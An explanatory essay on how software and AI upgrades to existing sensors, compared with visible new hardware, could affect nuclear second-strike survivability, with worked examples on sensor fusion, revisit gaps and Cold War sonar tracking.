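# Visible Military Hardware and Invisible Software Upgrades in the Nuclear Balance

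## What rivals can count, and what a disarming strike requires

The nuclear balance is the relation between the forces that nuclear-armed states use to threaten one another. Its stability depends less on who has more warheads than on whose warheads would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. While two rivals both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Much of the design of a nuclear arsenal serves to preserve this ability. States bury missiles in hardened silos, drive them around on trucks, or send them to sea in submarines that can stay submerged for months.

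Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's military forces, here its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is the disarming strike, a first strike that leaves the victim too few nuclear weapons to retaliate effectively. A more modest aim is damage limitation, in which a state that expects war anyway destroys enemy warheads on the ground so that fewer land. A disarming strike demands far more. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a paper for the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, reasons that even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage, so the attacker would have to be certain of destroying or disabling all of them. But how many weapons count as "too few" is a political judgement, and leaders in a desperate crisis might set a different threshold.

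### Three ways to stop retaliation

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before launch, cut the command and communications networks that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight.

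States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening and concealing them, according to Lieber and Press (2017) in *The New Era of Counterforce*. Silos are hardened, but their positions are known, so their survival depends on how close an incoming warhead can land. Missile submarines (nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles) and mobile launchers (large vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile) depend on concealment because they are fairly easy to destroy once an attacker finds them. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that better remote sensing is undercutting concealment.

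The command network is hard to destroy. The American one has more than 150 component systems, including infrared satellites, radars and command posts, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even cutting the network may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to bring about a launch if its leadership had died. Daryl Press is more worried about command systems. In the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, he argues that recent technology has weakened them more than any other part of nuclear arsenals.

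A defender has about thirty minutes to intercept a land-based missile fired between the United States and Russia or China, and may have to stop hundreds at once. The attacking missiles can also release decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors wasted on them.

These routes reinforce one another. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a state with good missile defences does not need as thorough a first strike, because its defences can intercept the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy similarly sees cyberattacks on command networks as a way to gain time for hunting submarines and launchers. An improvement too small to matter on one route could therefore still matter in combination with others. This is one reason to take software seriously, even though Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make a disarming strike feasible.

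### The chain of tasks against hidden forces

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker must complete a series of steps, and failure at any of them undermines the rest. The US Army's *The Joint Targeting Process and Procedures for Targeting Time-Critical Targets*, a manual shared by several American services, lists the steps as locate, identify, track, attack and evaluate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the Air Force's version to a 1996 forecast by General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff. He predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". That period has ended, and analysts still disagree about whether the claim holds for vehicles whose crews are trying to hide.

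Striking a silo requires little of this. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, in which planners schedule strikes roughly three or four days ahead, from dynamic targeting, in which they must run the whole sequence much faster against an unplanned target. Deliberate targeting suits silos but not a launcher that left its garage an hour ago.

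Finding mobile missiles and submarines depends mostly on hardware. There is nothing to analyse unless a sensor is pointed at the right stretch of road or ocean and works at a wavelength that gets through cloud or water. Software can help by telling operators where to look first.

Software contributes most to identifying targets. Each kind of target has a signature, a pattern of sound, radar reflection, heat or shape that an analyst or algorithm must distinguish from everything that resembles it. Lieber and Press modelled a hunt for North Korean launchers in which 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, while eight drones continuously watched about 97 percent of the road network. Loss objects that they count every launcher a sensor captures as recognised. The images would also show many ordinary trucks, and the volume of data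 could swamp human analysts. The objection is a good one, but if recognition is the bottleneck, improving it would help the hunt a great deal, and a state could do that without launching more satellites or drones.

Tracking mobile launchers takes both hardware and software. According to a grant proposal that the Stanton Foundation has posted as an example for applicants, regular coverage gaps of tens of minutes would let launchers repeatedly move tens of kilometres unseen. More satellites shorten such gaps, while software can only estimate where a launcher went during them. Software can also combine data from several sensors to reach a conclusion that none supports alone, a technique known as sensor fusion. Horowitz (2026) stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker would need all of this for every launcher at the same moment. The attacker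 would then have to send the positions to its weapons, and the weapons would have to arrive before the launchers drove off.

The missile used in a strike is hardware, but how soon it can be launched depends partly on how fast computers can turn a sighting into a target. In most unclassified models, Winter-Levy explains, the attacker covers the area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, of which a state has a limited number. An algorithm that shrinks the search area therefore reduces the number of warheads needed, and others cannot see this change.

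Enthusiasts for disarming strikes tend to overlook the need to confirm that targets have been destroyed. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes over 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and their crews reported destroying about eighty launchers. The official air power survey, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar. Loss acknowledges that sensors have improved a great deal since then, but the case still shows that a force can badly misjudge its own results, even in skies it largely controls.

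### What treaties could count

During the Cold War, each superpower had the simpler task of counting the other's weapons. By the 1970s they relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, to do this. The American programme Corona began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960. According to Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), its pictures ended the American debate over a "missile gap", a feared large Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

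Satellite photography shaped which weapons negotiators could limit. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972 capped launchers for intercontinental missiles and launch tubes on submarines. The second treaty, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never brought into force, added heavy bombers. Launchers were a sensible thing to count because silos take many months to dig and are hard to disguise, shipyards build submarine hulls where satellites can see them, and bombers park on airfields. Spare missiles stored in sheds would have been much harder to count. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

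Nobody could do the same for quality. A missile's accuracy depends on a guidance unit inside its casing, and a navy's ability to pick out a submarine's hum from a noisy recording depends on machines and analysts in a building on shore. Flight tests gave some clue to accuracy, and negotiators wrote a few rules for weapons that could be upgraded to a strategic role, but these agreements still relied mainly on counting large objects. According to Loss, the superpowers therefore competed for qualitative advantages once treaties had fixed the numbers at rough parity.

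Long and Green give some evidence of how well such advantages can stay hidden. In the 1950s the Air Force was choosing targets with the help of a programme named Wringer, which had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, many of them former prisoners of war. Yet most strategists at RAND, the American research institute where much early nuclear thinking took place, assumed that the United States did not know where Soviet air bases were. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about the programme's results, complained in 1960 that his colleagues came across to Air Force audiences as "babes in the woods". Long and Green argue that later American successes against submarines and mobile missiles are also poorly appreciated, even after declassification. This evidence concerns civilian experts, however, and Soviet intelligence had other sources, so Moscow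 may have known what they missed.

### Winter-Levy's argument about visibility

Winter-Levy applies the same contrast to AI. In this account, the danger to a second strike depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the threatened state's forces are vulnerable until it adapts, but it starts adapting only once it notices the threat. If a state uses AI to process intelligence that it already collects, the change could be "relatively invisible" to rivals, who may not learn that a breakthrough has occurred. If it instead covered the ocean with sensors or built massive missile defences, rivals could see the physical changes and would probably have time to prepare countermeasures.

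When the United States proposed a constellation of radar satellites called Space Radar, Li, a scholar at a Beijing university, could analyse how well it would track China's DF-31 launchers while it was still only a proposal. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* concluded that fairly simple countermeasures would put persistent tracking in doubt, although the American arsenal was so large that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed. Nobody could have done this analysis for an algorithm that the Pentagon had not announced.

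The contrast between visible hardware and invisible software has limits. Seeing a build-up is of limited use to a state that cannot afford to respond. Pimpale expects AI to matter mainly by making military hardware cheap, so that a leading state could deploy large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones and station tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals would see all of this and perhaps fall behind anyway. Rivals may also prepare for upgrades they cannot see. Nuclear planners tend to assume the worst, as Loss notes, and may start dispersing launchers or building more warheads against a capability they only suspect. Winter-Levy's claim still holds in a narrower form. A rival that cannot observe an upgrade cannot time its response to it, and will tend to do too much or too little.

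Three cases need separating here, because outsiders could see very different amounts of each.

The purest form of invisible upgrade changes only software. Analysts replace one algorithm with another, or technicians load new code into a radar or missile already in service. The number and appearance of satellites, submarines and launchers stay the same, so national technical means cannot photograph the change.

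Engineers can also put a better guidance unit, fuze or processor inside a weapon without changing its exterior. A count from orbit would again show no difference, but this leaves more traces than a software-only change, because factories have to make the parts, crews have to install them and, for something as important as guidance, the service will want test flights. Both kinds of change are invisible upgrades, meaning improvements to a deployed system that do not change what an outside observer can see or count from a distance. A well-placed spy could still report either.

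New platforms are visible to rivals, though to varying degrees. Thomson (1995) wrote in *Satellite Vulnerability* that reconnaissance satellites could no longer operate covertly, since even fairly poor states could track them and use their schedules to decide when to hide things. No satellite will spot a single listening device on the seabed, but the size of an ocean network reveals it. Horowitz expects that watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that it would first require advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

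Visible hardware and invisible software can also work together. Commercial companies now run fleets of imaging satellites that photograph the same spot several times a day. *The Standstill Conundrum*, a 2021 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that these images, together with AI tools for sorting them, are already beginning to make Russian and Chinese mobile missiles easier to find, and that submarines and launchers everywhere could lose their concealment within 20 or 25 years. Russia and China can count the satellites but cannot tell from the count how much American analysts can now learn from the images.

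## How much better software can get from sensors already in place

A satellite's camera or radar records numbers, and an analyst or algorithm turns them into a judgement such as "there is a launcher in this patch of forest". Better software can improve that judgement without any change to the satellite. How much it can improve depends on what the sensor recorded and how much of the recording anyone has examined.

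### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector's hit rate is the share of real targets that it reports. Its false alarm rate is the share of places without a target that it reports anyway. If operators require a closer match to a launcher before raising an alert, they get fewer false alarms but miss more launchers. A software upgrade improves this tradeoff, so operators can cut false alarms without missing more launchers.

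False alarms matter so much because launchers are rare. If a single launcher is somewhere in an area of a million square kilometres, a detector that checks each square kilometre with a 50% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 10,000 empty squares and has a 50% chance of flagging the right one. Each flagged square therefore has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing the launcher.

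Overall accuracy is a misleading measure for such a task, because a program that never reported a launcher would be correct for 999,999 of every million cells. Loss warns that training can push an algorithm towards never reporting launchers, since it has few pictures of launchers to learn from and many of other vehicles. Engineers can add artificial pictures of launchers to balance the training data, but the algorithm may then mistake ordinary vehicles for launchers because they resemble the artificial launchers.

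### Combining several sensors

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a target is present once the reports are in. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate), with one such factor for each sensor that reports a target

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sensor doesn't make an error in another more likely.

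Suppose a radar satellite, an infrared camera and a drone all watch the million cells, each with a 50% hit rate and 1% false alarms. Each report multiplies the odds by 50, so three reports on the same cell multiply them by 125,000. This raises the odds from about one in a million to 0.125 to 1, or a chance of about 11%. Counting cells gives the same answer, because all three sensors will flag about one wrong cell by coincidence and will flag the right one only an eighth of the time.

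If new software cuts each sensor's false alarm rate to 0.1% and leaves the hit rate unchanged, each report multiplies the odds that the launcher is there by 500. Three reports multiply the odds by 125 million, which makes the chance that the launcher is there about 99%, compared with less than 50% under the old software.

The attacker would still miss most launchers this way. All three sensors report a real launcher only one time in eight, because each has an even chance of missing it. An attacker who wants to catch more can settle for fewer matching reports, at the price of more false alerts. These are the results for one launcher among a million cells:

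| Matching reports required | Chance of catching the launcher | False alerts at 1% | False alerts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87.5% | about 29,700 | about 3,000 |
| At least two | 50% | about 300 | about 3 |
| All three | 12.5% | about 1 | about 0.001 |

In practice, the upgrade probably matters most in the middle row. Before it, an attacker who accepted any two matching reports faced about 300 wrong cells. Afterwards there are about three, few enough to send a drone to each or, with warheads to spare, to strike them all. With fewer false alarms, the attacker can act on weaker evidence, which raises the share of launchers caught from one in eight to one in two. Raising it much further requires a better hit rate or more looks.

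Other intelligence can substitute for better software. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, objects that sceptics judge image recognition as if it operated alone. If somebody sees a submarine leave its base, for example, the area of ocean to search shrinks drastically. In the formula, such a sighting raises the starting odds. If intelligence narrowed the launcher's position from a million cells to a thousand, three reports from the old sensors, with their 1% false-alarm rate, would be enough for a 99% chance that the launcher was in the reported cell.

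Kallenborn also points out that people can check what an algorithm flags, but concedes that this takes time. If each check takes one minute, a hundred analysts would need an hour and forty minutes to get through the 10,000 false alerts from a single detector. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they would need ten minutes, which is short enough to matter when the target is a vehicle driving away.

These calculations overstate the value of matching reports when sensors make the same mistakes. The tanker trucks in Loss's Scud example resembled launchers in both infrared and radar, so a second sensor tended to confirm the first one's mistake. Suppose that ten of the million cells hold a decoy or truck that sets off every sensor as readily as a launcher does. Three matching reports then point to the real launcher about one time in eleven, even if software removes every random false alarm. If the sensors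 always err together, three reports are no better evidence than one, and the chance that they point to the real launcher is about 1 in 2,000 even at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

The radar, the camera and the drone can also all miss the same launcher, for example when it is in a tunnel. If the three sensors always succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one caught the launcher would drop from 87.5% to 50%. Defenders can try to make sensors fail together. Li noted in 2007 that Chinese crews covered their launchers with camouflage nets designed to work across several parts of the spectrum. Fusion therefore helps most when the sources have different weaknesses, such as a radar image and an intercepted radio message.

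### What the recording does not contain

Information theory, the mathematical study of signals, puts a ceiling on what software can extract. The result is called the data processing inequality. Let X stand for whether a launcher is in a given cell, Y for what the sensor recorded, and Z for the output of an algorithm that works only from Y. Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

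I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof splits the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways, as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) and as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), where the bar means "once the variable after it is known". The algorithm had only Y to work from, so Z adds nothing once Y is known, and I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The two sums are equal and I(X;Y|Z) is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

The inequality does not show how far today's software falls short of the limit. If older methods discarded much of the information in a recording, a new method can bring large gains from the same data. One form of this is processing gain, the improvement in signal relative to noise that comes from better analysis rather than a better sensor. Cold War navies relied on it to pick out the faint hum of submarine machinery in sonar recordings. An algorithm can also use a road map, a spy's report or a library of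 known signatures alongside the image without violating the inequality, because these are additional data that somebody had to collect.

A sensor's resolution limits how much software can get from its images. SpaceNews reported an estimated resolution of 2.5 metres for Yaogan-41, a Chinese camera satellite in a very high orbit. Li estimated from photographs that the vehicle carrying China's DF-31 missile was 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so it would be about seven pixels long and one pixel wide in an image from Yaogan-41. An algorithm could hardly distinguish it from a lorry of the same length in a single image, though it could still use the vehicle's location, escort and movements.

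Loss similarly argues that a launcher differs from other trucks in its function, which is hard to judge from a picture. Part of the argument, about how badly the algorithms of 2019 reasoned about what they were shown, is now dated because AI has advanced so far since. But no advance in AI will change the fact that a truck with an empty missile canister and one with a loaded canister can look identical from above.

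Often the sensor records nothing useful. Li worked through the geometry for a satellite radar that detects moving vehicles. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of buildings ten metres high, the buildings block the beam until the satellite climbs to 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the reflection from the ground directly below swamps the signal. The satellite therefore has less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher. Trees with spreading crowns on both sides of the road cut the chance to almost nothing. In this mode the radar detects only moving objects, so it misses a launcher that slows to below about 2.4 km/h. The same satellite can image parked vehicles in another mode, but only if it switches in time.

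A defender can also attack the sensor. According to the Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), Russia has given a laser weapon called Peresvet to five of its missile divisions since 2018, and it can hide missile movements by blinding satellites. If the laser works, better image analysis will not find the launchers.

### Time between looks

A launcher can move during the revisit gap, the time between two looks at the same place by a given set of sensors. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h, which Li gives as the Chinese speed limit for the lowest grade of standard road on flat ground, covers 20 kilometres in 30 minutes. On open ground, it could then be anywhere within a circle of 20 kilometres' radius, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Halving the gap cuts the radius to 10 kilometres and the area to about 314 square kilometres, a quarter as much, because the area grows with the square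 of the time. No algorithm applied to the same passes can shrink the search area this way, because none of those passes recorded where the vehicle went in between.

The longer the gap, the more warheads the attacker needs. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres, and so covers 5.75 kilometres of road. At Li's average Chinese road density of 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, the larger circle holds about 214 kilometres of road, and the attacker needs about 37 warheads to destroy one launcher. After the smaller gap, the attacker needs about nine. China has built many more roads since, which raises both warhead counts.

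Software can still better estimate where in the circle the launcher is. Li describes an American radar system whose designers planned for the tracking software to assume that a vehicle kept its last known speed along the road, and to place a predicted track on every road leading out of each junction. If each junction offers two ways on, ten junctions leave up to 1,024 routes. Software with data on which bridges could bear a 55-tonne vehicle, or which forests a unit favoured, could discard most of them. It would have much less useful information about a crew that chose its turns at random.

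Software can also reduce the delay after a sensor takes an image, and here its effect is as large as that of new satellites. The launcher starts to move away from its photographed position at once. If analysts need 30 minutes to find it in the image, and the missile then flies for 14 minutes (Li's figure for one fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away), the launcher has 44 minutes to move and could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,700 square kilometres. If an algorithm finds the launcher in one minute, the circle shrinks to about 314 square kilometres. About 270 of those come from the flight time alone, which faster analysis cannot reduce.

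Software can also choose where satellites look. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, 2026), which runs America's spy satellites, credits AI with letting its satellites change their assignments as they go and coordinate with one another. One satellite's alert could then prompt the next one overhead to observe the same stretch of road. The satellites would pass at the same times, but the gap between observations of that road would shrink while the gap somewhere else grew. Rivals can predict when a satellite will pass, but have a much harder time telling where it is pointing. Redirecting satellites this way is the main way around the limit on revisit gaps, but it works only for places within reach of nearby satellites.

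### The satellites now overhead

The United States has recently moved from a reconnaissance fleet of a few large satellites to one that combines large and small ones. The NRO said in April 2026 that it had launched more than 200 satellites over the past few years, many of them for its "proliferated architecture", a large network of small satellites in low orbits. The network's sixteenth launch was on 5 December, according to *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026).

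Outsiders can follow this build-up closely through McDowell's public launch record, which lists the satellites in batches of up to 22, including pairs launched with ordinary Starlink internet satellites. Their payloads are harder to establish. They vary and include communications equipment as well as imaging sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The total number of satellites therefore overstates the number of cameras and radars.

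The NRO confirmed in May 2026 that its low-orbit satellites now support the detection of moving vehicles on the ground (Machi, 2026, *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*). Li examined this as a proposal two decades ago, assuming 21 radar satellites. The number doing this work today is secret, but the network as a whole has roughly ten times as many satellites as Li assumed. Trees and buildings can still block any one satellite's view, but with more satellites there is a better chance that one has a clear line of sight.

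The US Space Force counted more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of reconnaissance by mid-2026, with sensors including optical, radar and radio. The US Defense Intelligence Agency found that this fleet had tripled since 2018, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防情報局：中國衛星艦隊三年增三倍 天基武器成新威脅* (林, 2026). The same report cites Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, whose count, which includes weather satellites, put the American total at 643, up from 298 in 2018.

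These numbers mean short gaps between images. In 2024 Juliana Suess, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, put the time between Chinese low-orbit images of any one spot at under 30 minutes, in RUSI's *China's satellites are improving rapidly. The PLA will benefit*. That is just under the gap in the example above, so a vehicle moving at 40 km/h could still be anywhere in an area of up to 1,260 square kilometres by the next image. Cloud or darkness would also spoil some of the images.

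A satellite in geostationary orbit has no revisit gap because, at about 36,000 kilometres up, it circles the Earth once a day and stays above the same region. China has kept cameras there for about a decade. SpaceNews reported that the older ones could resolve nothing smaller than about 15 metres, compared with an estimated 2.5 metres for Yaogan-41, which China launched in December 2023. Four months earlier, China had launched Ludi Tance 4-01, the first radar satellite at this height, which can work through cloud and at night. It has a permanent view of a third of the Earth's surface, according to The Star's *China declassifies tech of world’s first high orbit radar satellite, worrying US* (2025).

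The published results are more modest than that coverage suggests. Chen's *Chinese radar images confirm US military fears* describes radar images of a moving oil tanker in the South China Sea. The tanker was about 340 metres long, some nineteen times the length of a DF-31 launcher. Clayton Swope, a former CIA analyst quoted in the RUSI article, thinks that Yaogan-41, used with other technologies, could let China follow car-sized objects across the whole Indo-Pacific. If so, the main difficulty would become recognising a vehicle rather than tracking it, and software matters more for recognition. Satellite surveillance of Asia would expose states that keep nuclear missiles on trucks there, such as India and North Korea, but not the United States, which has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles.

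Commercial satellites give states access to more images. A ranking by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, puts Chinese companies ahead in optical imagery, thermal imagery and one of the main radar bands, according to Defense Daily's *CSIS Report Notes Chinese ‘Commercial’ Remote Sensing Leads in Some Areas*. Ukraine uses images from a Western company's radar satellite, and the Space Force reports that Russian private military companies bought radar images from the Chinese firm Spacety. A rival that counts only a state's own satellites will therefore underestimate how many images that state can analyse.

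### Images nobody has examined

The NRO's new network made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. The agency's announcement does not include the share that went unexamined, and such figures are rarely public. The evidence for a backlog is mostly indirect. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in 2017 because people could not keep up with the video coming from drones. Loss quotes a former Marine officer who spent months in 2016 compiling a list of targets in western Iraq because collecting and processing the information was manual work. The backlog may have shrunk since then as algorithms took over some of the analysis, or grown as the number of satellites increased.

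The size of the unread stock affects how much software could still add. The chance of finding a launcher is roughly the chance that a sensor captured it, times the share of recordings examined, times the share of launchers recognised in those recordings. If sensors capture a launcher 90% of the time, and analysts examine a tenth of the images and recognise half of the launchers in them, they will find 4.5% of launchers. An algorithm that examined every image as accurately as the analysts would find 45%, and one that also recognised every launcher would find 90%. Finding more than that would require sensors to capture more launchers. A state with a large unread stock could therefore suddenly find many more launchers by improving its software. A rival might estimate the 90% from the satellites' orbits but would have to guess at the other two numbers.

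If software reads ten times as many images as analysts can, with the same false alarm rate, it also produces ten times as many false alarms. The extra coverage is useful only if the software is better than the analysts at telling targets from other objects, or if other intelligence has already narrowed the search.

Old images can supply that intelligence. Last year's pictures may show which garages a launcher uses, where it turns round and which roads its crew prefers, though not where it is today. If that history narrows a search from a million cells to a thousand, it helps as much as the tenfold cut in false alarms on all three sensors. Crews can make the history less useful by changing their habits. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few launchers to new hiding places, in cloudy weather and along routes the satellites cannot see. This would work whether or not China knew how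 well the Americans could read their images.

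## Cold War submarine tracking and the gains from signal processing

The best-documented case of better analysis transforming existing sensors is submarine tracking. During the 1950s the US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones along US coasts, and a new way of analysing their output extended their range from about a hundred miles to, at times, a whole ocean. The change could not have been photographed, but the Soviet Union eventually responded with longer-range missiles, guarded patrol areas and quieter submarines, which took away much of the advantage.

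### Tones, noise and two kinds of gain

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance but carries sound a long way, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening. Passive sonar consists of underwater microphones, called hydrophones, and equipment to analyse what they pick up. It sends out no sound, so it gives the submarine no warning. Detection depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the submarine's sound relative to everything else the hydrophones pick up, such as waves, shipping and animals.

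Submarines make two kinds of sound. Water flowing over the hull and bubbles collapsing around the propeller produce broadband noise, a hiss spread over many frequencies, much like the ocean's background noise. Pumps, generators, gears and propeller blades turn at steady rates and produce tones, each concentrated near a single frequency. Early nuclear submarines produced many tones because their reactor coolant pumps had to run constantly, whereas a diesel submarine could run quietly on its batteries.

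*The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a history of the US Navy's contest with Soviet submarines, describes two ways to raise the signal-to-noise ratio. One is array gain, which comes from combining many hydrophones so that sound from one direction adds up while noise from other directions partly cancels. The early American seabed arrays had 40 hydrophones spaced along 1,000 feet of cable, which could improve the ratio by a factor of up to about 40 if noise arrived equally from all sides. The arrays had to be long because low-frequency sound, which travels farthest, has long waves (15 metres at 100 hertz), and a short array cannot determine their direction.

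The Navy introduced LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and ranging) in the early 1950s to increase processing gain. LOFAR splits incoming sound into many narrow frequency bands to detect tones that stand out in any of them. The Navy could increase processing gain just by improving the equipment at the end of the cable, without laying the additional cable needed for more array gain.

### What a narrower filter adds

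Engineers measure these gains in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Suppose that ocean noise is spread evenly over a band 100 hertz wide and that a submarine's pump produces a steady tone somewhere within it. A filter 0.1 hertz wide, centred on the tone, passes the whole tone but only a thousandth of the noise:

gain = 10 × log₁₀(100 ÷ 0.1) = 30 dB

The operator need not know the tone's frequency in advance, because the analyser can run a thousand such filters side by side.

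The gain in range depends on how the sound spreads. If it spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so 30 dB multiplies the range by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. A sonar that could barely detect a tone at 10 kilometres could now detect it at about 320. If the sound stays within a horizontal layer of water (cylindrical spreading), its intensity falls only in proportion to distance, and the same 30 dB multiplies the range by 1,000. In the deep ocean, spreading is more spherical near the submarine and more cylindrical once a layer has trapped the sound.

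Real gains are usually smaller. Water absorbs some of the sound with each kilometre, especially at higher frequencies. A filter 0.1 hertz wide needs about ten seconds of sound, and the tone's frequency must stay steady for that long. If the submarine's speed towards the hydrophones changes by 1.5 metres per second, about three knots, a 100-hertz tone shifts by 0.1 hertz and moves into the next filter.

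The 30 dB figure also overstates the narrow filter's advantage, because a broadband receiver could use the same ten seconds to average out fluctuations in the noise. In perfectly steady noise, it could then detect a rise of about a tenth in total power. The narrow filters would still do better by about 9 dB, which roughly triples the range under spherical spreading. The ocean is never that steady, since one passing ship can raise the noise by far more than a tenth, so the practical advantage of looking for tones lies between 9 and 30 dB. Operators could increase it by watching for longer. Early analysers on American submarines burned their results onto a moving sheet of paper, where a persistent tone built up into a line.

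### From a hundred miles to an ocean basin

The seabed network was the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS. Western Electric installed a test array off the Bahamas in 1951, and by 1958 the Navy had arrays along both American coasts and off Hawaii. Engineers placed them in the deep sound channel. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises, and it bends towards the depth where it travels slowest. Low-frequency sound trapped there can travel hundreds of miles with little loss.

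According to Cote, the Navy began SOSUS because experiments had detected the broadband propeller noise of surface ships at roughly 100 miles. Once it added narrowband processing, the same arrays could sometimes detect targets across ocean basins. Thirty-two times 100 miles is 3,200 miles, roughly the width of the North Atlantic, so the simple calculation gives about the right range. The agreement is partly luck, because the 100-mile figure was for surface ships rather than submarines and the basin-wide detections happened only in good conditions.

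An array that detected a submarine across an ocean gave only its direction, so the Navy needed bearings from several widely separated arrays to estimate its position. Even then, the estimate was an area where the submarine probably lay, which could be very large if the nearest array was far away. Aircraft or submarines then had to search that area, and they often chased merchant ships and marine life because the system had a fairly high rate of false alarms. The patrol aircraft dropped sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that radio back what they pick up, and applied the same narrowband analysis to the signals.

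The Navy kept improving SOSUS through the 1960s and 1970s. It divided the hydrophones on some cables into two or three arrays facing different ways, and better computers on shore let analysts use ever finer frequency bands. Rivals could not observe the computing, though they might have inferred it from how American forces behaved. The Navy worried about this, so crews following up a SOSUS contact on a Soviet submarine used only passive methods. They also did much of their training against friendly or neutral targets, including diesel trawlers, which sounded like a diesel submarine recharging its batteries.

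### Following one submarine for 44 days

The Navy's declassified report on one such pursuit gives a rare view of the whole tracking process, and the Submarine Force Museum has reprinted an account of the pursuit from the magazine *Undersea Warfare*. In March 1978 the attack submarine USS Batfish, which towed a hydrophone array 1,100 feet long, left Norfolk, Virginia, to intercept a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine. Spy satellites and Norwegian intelligence had alerted the Navy that the Soviet boat was probably about to sail, and this alerted the SOSUS station covering the waters off Norway.

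Batfish found the Soviet submarine in the Norwegian Sea on 17 March, followed it for 51 hours and lost it in a storm. A patrol aircraft from Iceland searched for it, and Batfish regained firm contact late on 21 March. Batfish then followed the submarine for 44 days and 8,870 nautical miles. For 19 of those days the submarine was on alert with 16 nuclear missiles, much of the time about 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast.

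Signal processing was only part of this success. The Navy knew when to look from spies and satellites, and the Soviet crew made the task easier. They came to periscope depth twice a day, turned on a rigid schedule to check behind them, and often used active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound that others can detect. Commander Thomas Evans, Batfish's captain, had no doubt they would have changed these habits in wartime. Other trails failed. In October 1986, USS Augusta was following one Soviet submarine when it reportedly collided with another, a missile submarine it had not detected.

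### How good was American tracking?

Most civilian experts thought that no navy could trail a whole fleet of missile submarines. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that a navy could do so secretly for long. Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that such experts badly underrated American intelligence. They cite Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s. He recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines individually, knew which were in port, and had an attack submarine following those at sea. He felt "very comfortable" about the Navy's ability to do something serious to the Soviet missile submarine force at short notice.

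The numbers make this more believable than it first sounds. Cote reports that the Soviet Union had about 65 missile submarines in this period and kept 80 to 90 percent of them in port. That left between seven and thirteen at sea, split between two oceans, for nearly a hundred American attack submarines to track. But tracking a peacetime patrol is much easier than tracking a fleet that has put to sea in a crisis, and the United States would have had to attack the submarines in port separately.

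Long and Green take no position on whether a first strike would have worked at any particular time. The Navy has released patrol reports on trailing, but most of what intercepted communications contributed remains secret, so they often have to infer it. They reason, for example, that taps on Soviet naval cables "surely" helped. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but predicted that defenders of the older view would object to how often they rely on words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have".

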